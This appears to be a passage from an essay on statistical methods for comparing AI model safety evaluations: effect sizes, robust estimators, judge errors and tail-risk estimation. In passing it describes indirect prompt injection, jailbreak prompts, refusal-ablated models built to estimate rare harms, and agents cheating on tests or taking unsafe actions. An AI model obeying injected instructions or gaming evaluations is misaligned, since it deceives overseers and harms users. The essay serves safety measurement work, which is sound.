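Standardising expresses differences on every test in units of spread, but equal effect sizes don't imply equal harm. A d of 0.30 could mean fewer rude replies on one test and fewer instructions for making weapons on another. Standardising can also reverse which of two tests shows the larger gap, even when both report a percentage of safe responses.

Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The rates below are averages over the models, and d treats the responses as independent.

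| Test | Safe, multiple choice | Safe, open-ended | Gap in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) | 33.7% | 53.3% | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 79.3% | 85.0% | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | 4.8 | 0.28 |

In points, the gap on BBQ is smaller than the gap on TruthfulQA, but it is nearly twice as large in d because scores vary little when almost every response is safe. The gap on sycophancy is four times as large as the gap on BBQ in points, but less than 1.5 times as large in d.

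The models were the same in both formats, so these shifts of about 5 to 20 points came from how the test measured them. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. The choice of format can also reverse a comparison between models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice and lost by 15 points in the open-ended version.

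This last result is as much a problem for raw differences as for d, because no calculation on the final scores can correct for a difference in format or scoring.

### What standardising is still useful for

One argument for standardised effects is that many judge scores have no natural rate or unit. A gap of 0.8 on a judge's 10-point scale means little to someone who has never used it, whereas d at least compares the gap with the usual variation. But A depends even less on the judge's scale, since it does not change under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. When both versions take the same test with the same judge, their scores are already on the same scale, and *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial for medical reviewers, lists standardising in that situation as a common mistake.

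The case for standardising is stronger when researchers must combine tests that use different graded scales. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, cite evidence that health professionals interpret standardised differences more accurately than raw ones, and that standardised differences may vary somewhat less between studies. But in their own analysis of depression trials, the average standardised benefit of psychotherapy over control groups ranged from 0.65 to 1.24 for the same trials, depending on whether they used final scores or changes from the start, which standard deviation they divided by, and how strongly they assumed patients' first and last scores were correlated. They suggest using a standard deviation estimated for the whole population instead of one from each trial.

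Researchers can also translate a pooled result into familiar units. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* gives the effect of the antidepressant paroxetine as 0.31 standard deviations and as 2.47 points on a well-known depression scale. *Simultaneous synthesis of treatment effects and mapping to a common scale* proposes estimating the relationship between scales directly, which avoids the noise added by each trial's standard deviation. Safety researchers could similarly estimate the relationship between two judges' scales by having both judges score the same responses. For yes-or-no results, they can pool risk ratios or odds ratios without using a standard deviation.

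Standardised effects are most clearly useful in planning. The d of 0.04 for a fall in harmful responses from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is a poor measure of the harm avoided, but it correctly indicates that the fall is hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, an evaluation needs about 10,700 prompts per version when calculated from d, or about 8,400 from h. Both figures are rough, because the new version would probably give only about one harmful response. Anyone who can guess the two rates can do this calculation without d, since the rates determine the variances. Planning therefore needs a standardised guess only for graded scores whose spread is still unknown.

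## What safety scores look like and how comparisons are reported

The case against Cohen's d rests partly on two claims about the data. The first, that two versions' scores usually vary by different amounts, is true of nearly every safety test. There is much weaker evidence for the second, that extreme scores are common enough to distort means and standard deviations, at least for scores with a fixed minimum and maximum.

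### Why the variances differ

The variance of a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p), nearly equals the failure rate p when failures are rare, so halving the rate roughly halves the variance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from tests of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a document or web page to redirect a model. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attack counts as one pass or failure, the variance fell 17-fold, from 0.0363 to 0.0021.

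With equal numbers of attacks, d for this 18-fold reduction is 0.26, a small effect by Cohen's labels. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI gives refusal rates of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for Astra. Failures fell less than fivefold there, but d is 0.81, which Cohen's labels class as large.

The mean of graded scores limits their variance but doesn't determine it. On a scale from 0 to M, scores with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(M − μ), which they reach only when every score is 0 or M. The scores in the running example reach this maximum, which is 1.2 × 8.8 = 10.56 for the old version. A judge that also gave intermediate scores would produce less variance for the same mean. The maximum approaches zero as a model's mean harm score does, so a very safe version's scores can hardly vary.

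A bounded scale also limits how much one response can change the mean. A response cannot score 1,000, as one did in the earlier example, on a scale that ends at 10. Changing one of 1,000 scores from 0 to 10 moves the mean by 0.01, while the gap between the versions is 0.8. Because the scores are bounded, their variance is always finite. Their problems are skew, ties and clusters of scores at the ends of the scale.

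### Heavy tails in toxicity scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the extreme scores in a standard toxicity evaluation are heavy-tailed. Four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 text openings from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

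Zhou took the scores above a high threshold and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Under this distribution, the share of those scores that lie more than y above the threshold is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. The tail shrinks exponentially if ξ is 0, shrinks more slowly, as a power law, if ξ is positive, and stops at an upper limit if ξ is negative. The variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

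With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates were 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.21 for Mistral-Nemo. Toxicity scores are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so their variance must be finite. The estimates nevertheless imply infinite variance for all four models, in which case Cohen's d would have no population value to estimate. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the distribution for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold to the 99th percentile, Mistral-Nemo's estimate went from 1.21 to −1.01.

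Zhou attributes this to the upper limit on the scores. Of Mistral-Nemo's scores above the higher threshold, 14% were over 0.9. Detoxify scored a fictional violent threat, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument all above 0.995 and within 0.003 of one another. Zhou shows that scores bunched near the limit push the estimate towards −1, which accounts for the second Mistral-Nemo figure.

It explains the positive estimates less well. A more likely cause is the classifier's last step, which uses a logistic function to turn an unbounded internal score into a probability. For small probabilities this function is almost exponential, and the exponential of a variable with an exponentially shrinking tail has a power-law tail. Toxicity scores could then look heavy-tailed over most of their range and pile up only near 1.

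Reversing that step deals with both problems. Zhou replaced each probability s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), and refitted the distribution above the 99th percentile. The tail indices were now −0.004 for Qwen, −0.055 and −0.099 for the smaller and larger Llama, and −0.179 for Mistral-Nemo, and the distribution fitted all four. The threshold changed along with the scale, so comparing the two fits doesn't isolate the transformation's effect. The new threshold also left only about 300 scores per model, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's protocol requires. But Qwen's tail index on the logit scale had a median of −0.003 across thresholds from the 70th percentile to beyond the 98th, which suggests that the transformation caused most of the change.

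This isn't a reason to calculate d from logits. On the logit scale, a change from 0.001 to 0.003 is as large as one from 0.5 to 0.75, so differences between harmless completions would count as much as differences between harmless and toxic ones. Raw scores are the better measure of average toxicity, but they are very skewed. In Zhou's pilot run on Qwen, the mean was 0.0027 and the worst tenth of completions averaged 0.0206, so that tenth accounted for about 76% of the measured toxicity. A 20% trimmed mean would discard all of those completions.

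The pilot also shows how easily a small test can suggest a difference in tails. Zhou ran Qwen normally and with random noise added to its inputs, using 2,000 prompts for each condition. The tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit. However, only 100 scores in each condition were above the threshold, so the gap of 0.28 had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

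In large samples, the number of scores above the threshold that each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap Δ is

n ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Detecting a gap of 0.10 between tail indices near zero takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. Detecting the difference in means in the running example takes about 177 prompts per version.

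Zhou tested whether the tail index could separate models that look alike on simpler measures. Only one of the six pairs, Qwen and the larger Llama, had similar means and similar averages over the worst tenth. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou had set in advance, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At the 97th percentile the pair seemed to differ by 0.139, but this result disappeared at neighbouring thresholds. A modest difference could still exist, because in simulations Zhou's criteria detected a true gap of 0.10 only 46% of the time. Mistral-Nemo differed from the other models by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 on both simpler measures, which were therefore enough to distinguish it.

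### Scores without an upper limit

Zhou also rescored the completions with a measure that has no upper limit, the average improbability of the text according to another language model. The tail indices ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, well below the 0.5 at which variance becomes infinite, but these figures are rough because the distribution did not fit any model's scores. The highest-scoring text was stray code, boilerplate and leftover formatting, which are unusual but not harmful.

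Counts and costs in agent tests are a more plausible source of extreme scores, because an agent can delete any number of files or make an unauthorised payment of any size. A few runs could then supply most of the total harm, and Zhou's toxicity results don't show how often that happens. A spending limit bounds the score, but may not help much. If the limit is $100,000 and most runs lose nothing, the mean and standard deviation still depend on a handful of runs. Evaluators who record such scores should plot them and report how much of the total comes from the worst few runs before choosing an effect size.

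### A study that reports Cohen's d

*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested three models on 300 questions about children's health. Keyword rules gave each answer a safety score from 0 to 15. An answer earned 5 points for recommending a medical professional, 3 for avoiding a definite diagnosis, up to 3 for cautious wording, 2 for recognising urgency and 2 for avoiding specific doses. The median was 10 for every model. The 25th percentile was also 10 for the two smaller models, so at least a quarter of their answers scored exactly 10.

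One analysis compared 30 adversarial questions, in which an anxious parent presses for a definite answer, with the other 270. Mistral-7B scored 1.09 points higher on the adversarial questions, and Zolfaghari reports a d of 0.72, a medium effect by Cohen's thresholds. The benchmark's description counts 150 adversarial questions, and the paper doesn't explain why the counts differ.

The paper gives no standard deviations for the two sets of questions, so readers can't calculate unpooled d. It gives an overall standard deviation of 1.51 for Mistral's 300 scores. The reported d of 0.72 appears to be the difference in means, 1.09, divided by this overall standard deviation, which includes the gap between the groups. Removing that gap gives a pooled standard deviation of 1.48 and a d of 0.74. Using 1.51 for both groups also reproduces the published confidence interval and p-value, so readers can't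 tell from them whether the groups' spreads differed.

The missing figures matter because the groups are so unequal in size. Unpooled d would be 0.53 if the adversarial scores had twice the standard deviation of the others, and 0.90 if they had half. Pooled d would be 0.74 in both cases because 270 of the 300 scores come from one group.

Zolfaghari also compared the models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.36 and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B averaged 9.70, with standard deviations of 1.45 and 3.17. Each model answered all 300 questions, so pooled and unpooled d are equal, at 0.27. The paper reports 0.225, which seems to be the average difference per question divided by the standard deviation of those differences, because multiplying it by √300 gives a t statistic of 3.9, which matches the published p-value of 0.0001. The paper thus uses the name "Cohen's d" for two different calculations and applies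 Cohen's thresholds to both.

A larger problem is that Zolfaghari gave the 70B model a score of 0, the worst possible safety score, for each of 24 answers that the service running it failed to return. Without these zeros, the model's mean rises to about 10.54, its standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and it scores slightly higher than the 8B model (d of about 0.13). Its rate of recommending a professional rises from 91.3% to 99.3%. Zolfaghari says that the conclusions survive when the failures are left out, but the published means and standard deviations contradict this for the comparison between the two Llama models.

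The unequal variance in this study is therefore mostly an artefact of missing data. A 20% trimmed mean would have discarded the zeros, which make up 8% of the model's scores, and a Huber estimator would have limited their influence. Excluding the zeros and reporting the failure rate separately would be simpler and clearer.

The scoring also needs checking, because no choice of standardiser can correct any errors in it. Llama-3.1-8B gave a definite diagnosis in 7.7% of answers, recommended seeing a professional in 98.7%, almost never used cautious phrases and, according to the paper, never recognised an emergency. A model with those rates could average at most about 9.8 points under the published rules, but Llama's reported mean is 10.36.

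### Twenty models and no clear difference

An evaluator can also report a significance test without an effect size. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used Aymara AI software to write 25 test prompts for each of ten safety policies, covering subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and impersonation. A judge model marked each response safe or unsafe, and agreed with a human rater on 93% of a sample. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 226.

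The average share of safe responses ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Contreras compared the 20 models with an analysis of variance, which measures how much group averages differ relative to the variation within groups, and obtained F(19, 180) = 1.68 (p = 0.04). In a follow-up test that corrects for the number of comparisons, no pair of models differed significantly, even though the best and worst were 34 percentage points apart.

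Cohen's d depends on what counts as an observation. Contreras used ten scores per model, one for each policy, and the policies differed greatly in difficulty. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The standard deviations, 21 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 30 points for Command R, mostly reflect these differences between policies. Using them to standardise the 34-point gap between the two models gives a d of about 1.3, compared with about 0.8 if individual responses are the observations.

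Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to the small number of scores per model. But every model faced the same ten policies, so the analysis could have separated the difficulty of the policies from the differences between models. The published F values, 1.68 for models and 37.37 for policies, imply that models account for about 15% of the variation in scores and policies for about 64%, which leaves 21% unexplained. Measured against that remainder, the F value for models rises to about 6.4, and the p-value is far below 0.001. The smallest significant gap between two models falls from about 41 points to about 21. The best and worst models in this study therefore differ clearly, which the original analysis did not detect.

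### Rates without intervals

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported only rates in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They took 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a screen that asks for payment before a download, and recorded the next action that each of eight AI agents chose. An action could be safe, unsafe or neither, as when an agent tapped an irrelevant part of the screen. The main analysis used the 684 moments that a program could score.

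They gave no error bars for the agents, on the grounds that the rates are "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets". The rates are exact for what each agent did on those 684 occasions, but most readers want to know how an agent would behave on similar occasions, of which the 684 are a sample. The last column of the table gives approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

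| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Interval for the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 8.1% to 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 5.9% to 9.9% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 7.3% to 11.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 37.8% to 45.2% |

GELab-Zero is clearly the worst of these four on unsafe actions. The order of the other three is uncertain. Gemini and Claude differ by 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.5 if the two sets of answers are independent. These intervals cover only chance variation between similar moments. Tang and colleagues chose the cases to cover a range of risks, so neither the rates nor the intervals indicate how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use.

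The study also shows that the choice of what to score can matter far more than the choice of standardiser. The difference between Gemini and AutoGLM has a d of only 0.03 for unsafe actions but 0.97 for safe actions. AutoGLM does little harm mainly because it usually fails to do anything relevant. Removing the screenshots from five other agents had a similar effect. Their average unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while their average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. With an effect size based on unsafe actions alone, that change would look like an improvement in safety.

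### What developers publish

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI compares versions mainly by the share of responses that comply with its safety policies. It gives 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and says that a decline on hateful image prompts is not statistically significant. It also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 agentic coding tasks.

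Anthropic's summaries describe several comparisons in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. Its results on election integrity were also slightly lower, but "within the margin of error". In an earlier release, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent models. These phrases give the direction of a change, but readers need both rates to judge its size.

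Even exact rates can mislead if the old version influenced the choice of prompts. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around cases its existing models handled badly, and attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects the earlier models to score lower on these jailbreaks. This selection accounts for part of the gap between old and new models, and dividing the gap by a standard deviation doesn't remove that part. To test whether the improvement generalises, OpenAI took half the jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. It also warns against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

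None of these comparisons uses Cohen's d or any other standardised difference. A few documents from two companies can't show how common d is across the industry, but they suggest that it is used more in research papers than in release decisions. When the score is pass-or-fail, readers lose little without d, because they can calculate it from the two rates if the groups are equal in size, but they couldn't calculate the rates from d.

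## Whether rare severe outputs should be down-weighted

Outlier-resistant methods limit the influence of extreme scores, on the assumption that they are contamination. This is sensible in many fields. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, use trimmed means for online experiments at Shopify, where most measurements are zero and a few are very large. A shop comparing two page designs loses little by ignoring one huge order that neither design caused.

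Safety scores often have the same shape, but the few large values may reflect the harm that the evaluators were looking for. Down-weighting them could remove evidence of that harm along with the noise.

### How resistant estimates collapse

In the running example, 12% of the old version's responses and 4% of the new version's score 10, and the rest score 0. Both medians are 0. The highest 200 of each version's 1,000 scores include every harmful response, so both 20% trimmed means and both Winsorised variances are also 0. Trimmed d is therefore 0.642 × 0/0, which is undefined.

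Huber estimates fail because their cut-off is a multiple of the median absolute deviation, which is 0 for both versions. Venables and Ripley's standard R function, in *huber.R*, stops with the error "cannot estimate scale: MAD is zero for this sample". An alternative in Debian's *huber.R* returns the median with a warning. An evaluator who missed the warning would see 0 for both versions and conclude that nothing had changed.

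Graded scores collapse in the same way if enough of them are tied. When all harmless responses get the minimum score, the median and the median absolute deviation are 0 if fewer than half of the responses are harmful. The 20% trimmed mean and the Winsorised variance are 0 if no more than 20% are harmful. Trimming less lowers this threshold but does not remove it. With 5% trimmed from each end, the old version's trimmed mean is 0.78 but the new version's is still 0, so further improvement would not change it.

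R users discussed the problem on a mailing list after Feiming Chen tried a Huber function on data in which more than half the values were 7.19. Chen objected that the other values were not all outliers. Martin Maechler, who maintains the robustbase package, replied that in this limiting case they were all outliers. If more than half the observations are identical, any measure of spread that can withstand contamination of almost half the data must be 0.

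One reply in *"hubers" function in R MASS library* (Rohan, 2011) suggested using the mean absolute deviation from the median instead. In the running example, this gives Huber estimates of 0.22 and 0.022, so harm appears to fall tenfold when it fell threefold. The estimates also lose much of their resistance to outliers, because a single score of 1,000 would raise the old version's estimate by more than 80%.

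Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give a more general limit. The breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that someone must replace to make an estimate useless, which for a measure of spread means sending it to infinity or zero. If a share Δ of the scores has the same value, the breakdown point of any measure of spread that scales with the data is at most

(1 − Δ)/2

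The limit is 6% for the old version, where 88% of scores are zero, and 2% for the new one, where 96% are zero. Davies and Gather also define a modified median absolute deviation that reaches this limit. It is the smallest distance from the median that includes at least (1 + Δ)/2 of the scores, where Δ is the largest share of scores tied at a single value within that distance.

For both versions in the running example, this distance is 10. With the usual tuning constant, the Huber cut-off is then 13.45, so no score is down-weighted and the Huber estimates equal the ordinary means. Dividing their difference by 10 gives 0.08, so on yes-or-no scores the repair just reproduces the raw difference in harmful-response rates. The repair does provide some protection on a scale without a ceiling, where a single score of 1,000 would move the old version's estimate only from 1.2 to about 1.205.

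### When the extreme score is a mistake

Supporters of resistant methods can reply that some extreme scores are grading errors. On a bounded scale, one such error barely moves the mean of a large test. But if only one response in a thousand is harmful, wrongly scoring one harmless response as 10 doubles the model's apparent harm.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the content that users see. If the true rate of violations is θ, the labeller catches a share r of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless items, then

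measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When the true rate of harmful outputs, θ, and the false-positive rate, f, are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are harmless. Anyone who knows f and the share of harmful outputs that get flagged, r, can recover θ as (measured rate − f)/(r − f), although uncertainty about f makes this correction imprecise when harm is rare.

Misses and false alarms distort comparisons in different ways. The table applies the formula to the running example and to the tenfold fall in a rare harm.

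| True harmful responses per 1,000, old / new | Judge | Measured, old / new | Risk ratio | Fewer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 40 | No errors | 120 / 40 | 3.0 | 80 |
| 120 / 40 | Misses half of harmful responses | 60 / 20 | 3.0 | 40 |
| 120 / 40 | Flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses | 121 / 41 | 3.0 | 80 |
| 1 / 0.1 | No errors | 1 / 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 / 0.1 | Misses half of harmful responses | 0.5 / 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 |
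| 1 / 0.1 | Flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses | 2.0 / 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

If a judge misses half the harmful outputs in each group, the difference between the groups' rates halves but their ratio stays the same. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses the same reasoning to defend reporting odds ratios from a judge that often misses what it should detect. This reasoning holds only if the judge misses the same share in both groups. False alarms barely change the difference, but they can make a large relative reduction in a rare harm look much smaller.

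### How often judges are wrong

Judges' published error rates vary widely, as does whether their errors are mostly false alarms or misses. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked a judge's labels for 500 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless responses (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones (2%). All 43 false alarms were refusals that then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A safer model that explains its refusals could therefore score worse.

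In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 10 harmless ones. The paper reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 responses. Its published figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, one judge made 5 to 20 times as many misses as false alarms, depending on its instructions, while another made more false alarms than misses.

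False alarms are especially common when attackers search for responses that a judge will flag. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people re-graded 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful in tests of five attack methods on four models. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The 78% figure doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, and it doesn't measure how often the judge missed harmful responses, because people labelled only the flagged ones.

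A low score can also be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. When such a judge reports a rate of zero, no correction can recover the true rate without human labels. The resistant estimators don't help, because the score for a missed harm looks ordinary.

### Re-grading the highest scores

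Telling a real harm from a grading error requires reading the response, and resistant statistics can help find the responses to check. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes a rule that flags any value more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. When most scores are tied, the robust standard deviation is 0, so the rule would flag every harmful response, which suits this purpose.

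In the running example, people would need to re-grade 160 of the 2,000 responses, ideally without knowing which version wrote each one. Suppose they confirm 110 of the old version's 120 harmful responses but only 20 of the new version's 40. The rates become 11% and 2%, the risk ratio rises from 3 to 5.5, and d rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The confirmed responses keep their full weight and the misgraded ones get corrected scores, so there is no need to down-weight either.

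Re-grading only the high scores can lower a measured rate but never raise it, so evaluators should also re-grade a random sample of the low scores. If they re-grade 300 of the new version's 960 unflagged responses and find none harmful, about 1% of the 960, or roughly ten responses, could still be harmful. A sample of this size is too small to be useful for a harm that occurs once per thousand responses.

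Dobi and colleagues use a similar check when a measured rate changes unexpectedly. They relabel the same items and send those that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real. Larger evaluations may need automated help. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered it infeasible to read every transcript when looking for cheating on its tests, so it used AI reviewers to help.

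A second judge is cheaper than a person, but the two judges may make the same mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed much more on violence and extremism than on operational misuse. Using several judges can work reasonably well. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. The 39 mismatches would still far outnumber the real cases of a harm that occurs once per thousand responses.

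The UK AI Security Institute has developed a way to assess judges and models together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a regression to scores from both people and automated graders. In simplified form,

underlying score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

The regression converts the underlying score into the probability of each score on the rubric. The grader effect measures how harsh or lenient each grader is overall, and the grader-by-model effect measures whether a grader favours one model. The grader-by-model effect matters more when comparing two versions, because a grader that is harsher on the new version can create or hide a difference, whereas equal harshness may leave their order intact. The framework can also test whether graders disagree more on particular prompts, and it separates consistent bias from random noise.

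*Skewed Score* uses only simulated data in its examples, so they show how the method works but not how often real judges are wrong. The method is also better at finding consistent tendencies than rare mistakes. A judge that graded 999 of 1,000 harmless responses correctly but gave the other a 10 would have almost no measurable bias, and only re-grading that response would reveal the error.

### The average of the worst tenth

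If the severe scores are real, evaluators can measure them directly, for example with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). This measure from finance is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Zhou used it for toxicity scores.

Suppose version A scores 1 on 500 of 1,000 prompts and 0 on the rest, while version B scores 10 on 50 prompts and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
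|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 1 | 5 |

Models A and B have equal means, so d is 0. The trimmed mean excludes B's severe failures, so B appears perfectly safe, while CVaR includes them. If a score of 10 means serious injury and a score of 1 means a rude remark, most people would prefer A.

CVaR is most useful for graded scores and adds less when scores are yes-or-no. In the running example, the worst tenth of the old version's scores are all 10, while the worst tenth of the new version's contain 40 tens and 60 zeros, so the averages are 10 and 4. Cutting the old version's rate from 12% to 10% wouldn't change its CVaR, and below 10%, CVaR is ten times the mean. Evaluators should choose in advance what share of the worst scores to average, because a different share can change which version looks worse.

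M-estimation covers this measure as well as the resistant ones. The 90th percentile is the value c that minimises

c + average of max(score − c, 0) / 0.1

and the minimum is the average of the worst tenth. Choosing M-estimation therefore doesn't settle whether to down-weight the tail or measure it.

Judge errors affect CVaR more than the mean. If the judge wrongly scored ten of the new version's harmless responses as 10, the version's mean would rise by 0.1 and its CVaR by 1. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines cases where human and machine scorers disagree about toxicity. Its experiment used a toxicity classifier in place of the human scorer and a deliberately biased version of that classifier as the machine scorer, so the results may not carry over to real human judgments. Developers can also train models on CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning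 of Large Language Models* (2026) does this to make a model more cautious about its worst responses.

### Estimating harms too rare to observe

An average of the worst tenth can't include a harm that never occurs in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., ICML 2026) estimates the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a particular prompt, even if it does so only once in thousands of attempts.

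They use importance sampling. First they make an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. This version gives harmful responses much more often. They then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version:

estimated probability = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, h is 1 if the judge considers response xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of xᵢ under the original and unsafe versions. Suppose 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful response, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples from the original version would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

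The weights become unstable if the unsafe version differs too much from the original. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues mixed the two versions' predictions or switched back to the original model partway through a response. They chose the settings using 10% of the prompts.

They tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker for harms this rare, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful response on average, and the main comparison left out prompts for which ordinary sampling found none.

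Repeated sampling also changed how the models compared. When each model gave a single response, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. An effect size calculated from the single responses would have shown no difference between the models.

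The wording of a request mattered even more. Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but for a paraphrase it was 19%. Angell and colleagues therefore also estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts will carry a risk above a chosen level. If one prompt in 1,000 does, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 new prompts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

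The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models without the developer's help. It also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones, even an accurate estimate of the judge's flag rate will be at least ten times the true rate of harm.

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harm to build the unsafe version. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's weights with a training signal that doesn't require such examples. They tested the method on two small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. These events, such as the appearance of particular tokens,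 had verifiable probabilities, so the results don't establish the same accuracy for harmful behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also warn that the importance weights can themselves be heavy-tailed, so a few responses may determine the estimate. Trimming the largest weights would make the estimate more stable but bias it downwards, possibly by removing the most plausible route to the harm.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely closed models are to produce extreme responses by searching through prompts in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme responses and explores similar ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The study used as few as 200 evaluations and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it measured only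 excessively long or repetitive output. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

### Reporting typical and worst behaviour separately

A possible compromise is to report one figure for typical behaviour and another for the tail, since a single effect size can't convey both. For versions A and B above, the trimmed means and the averages of the worst tenth would together show that B usually behaves better but fails more severely.

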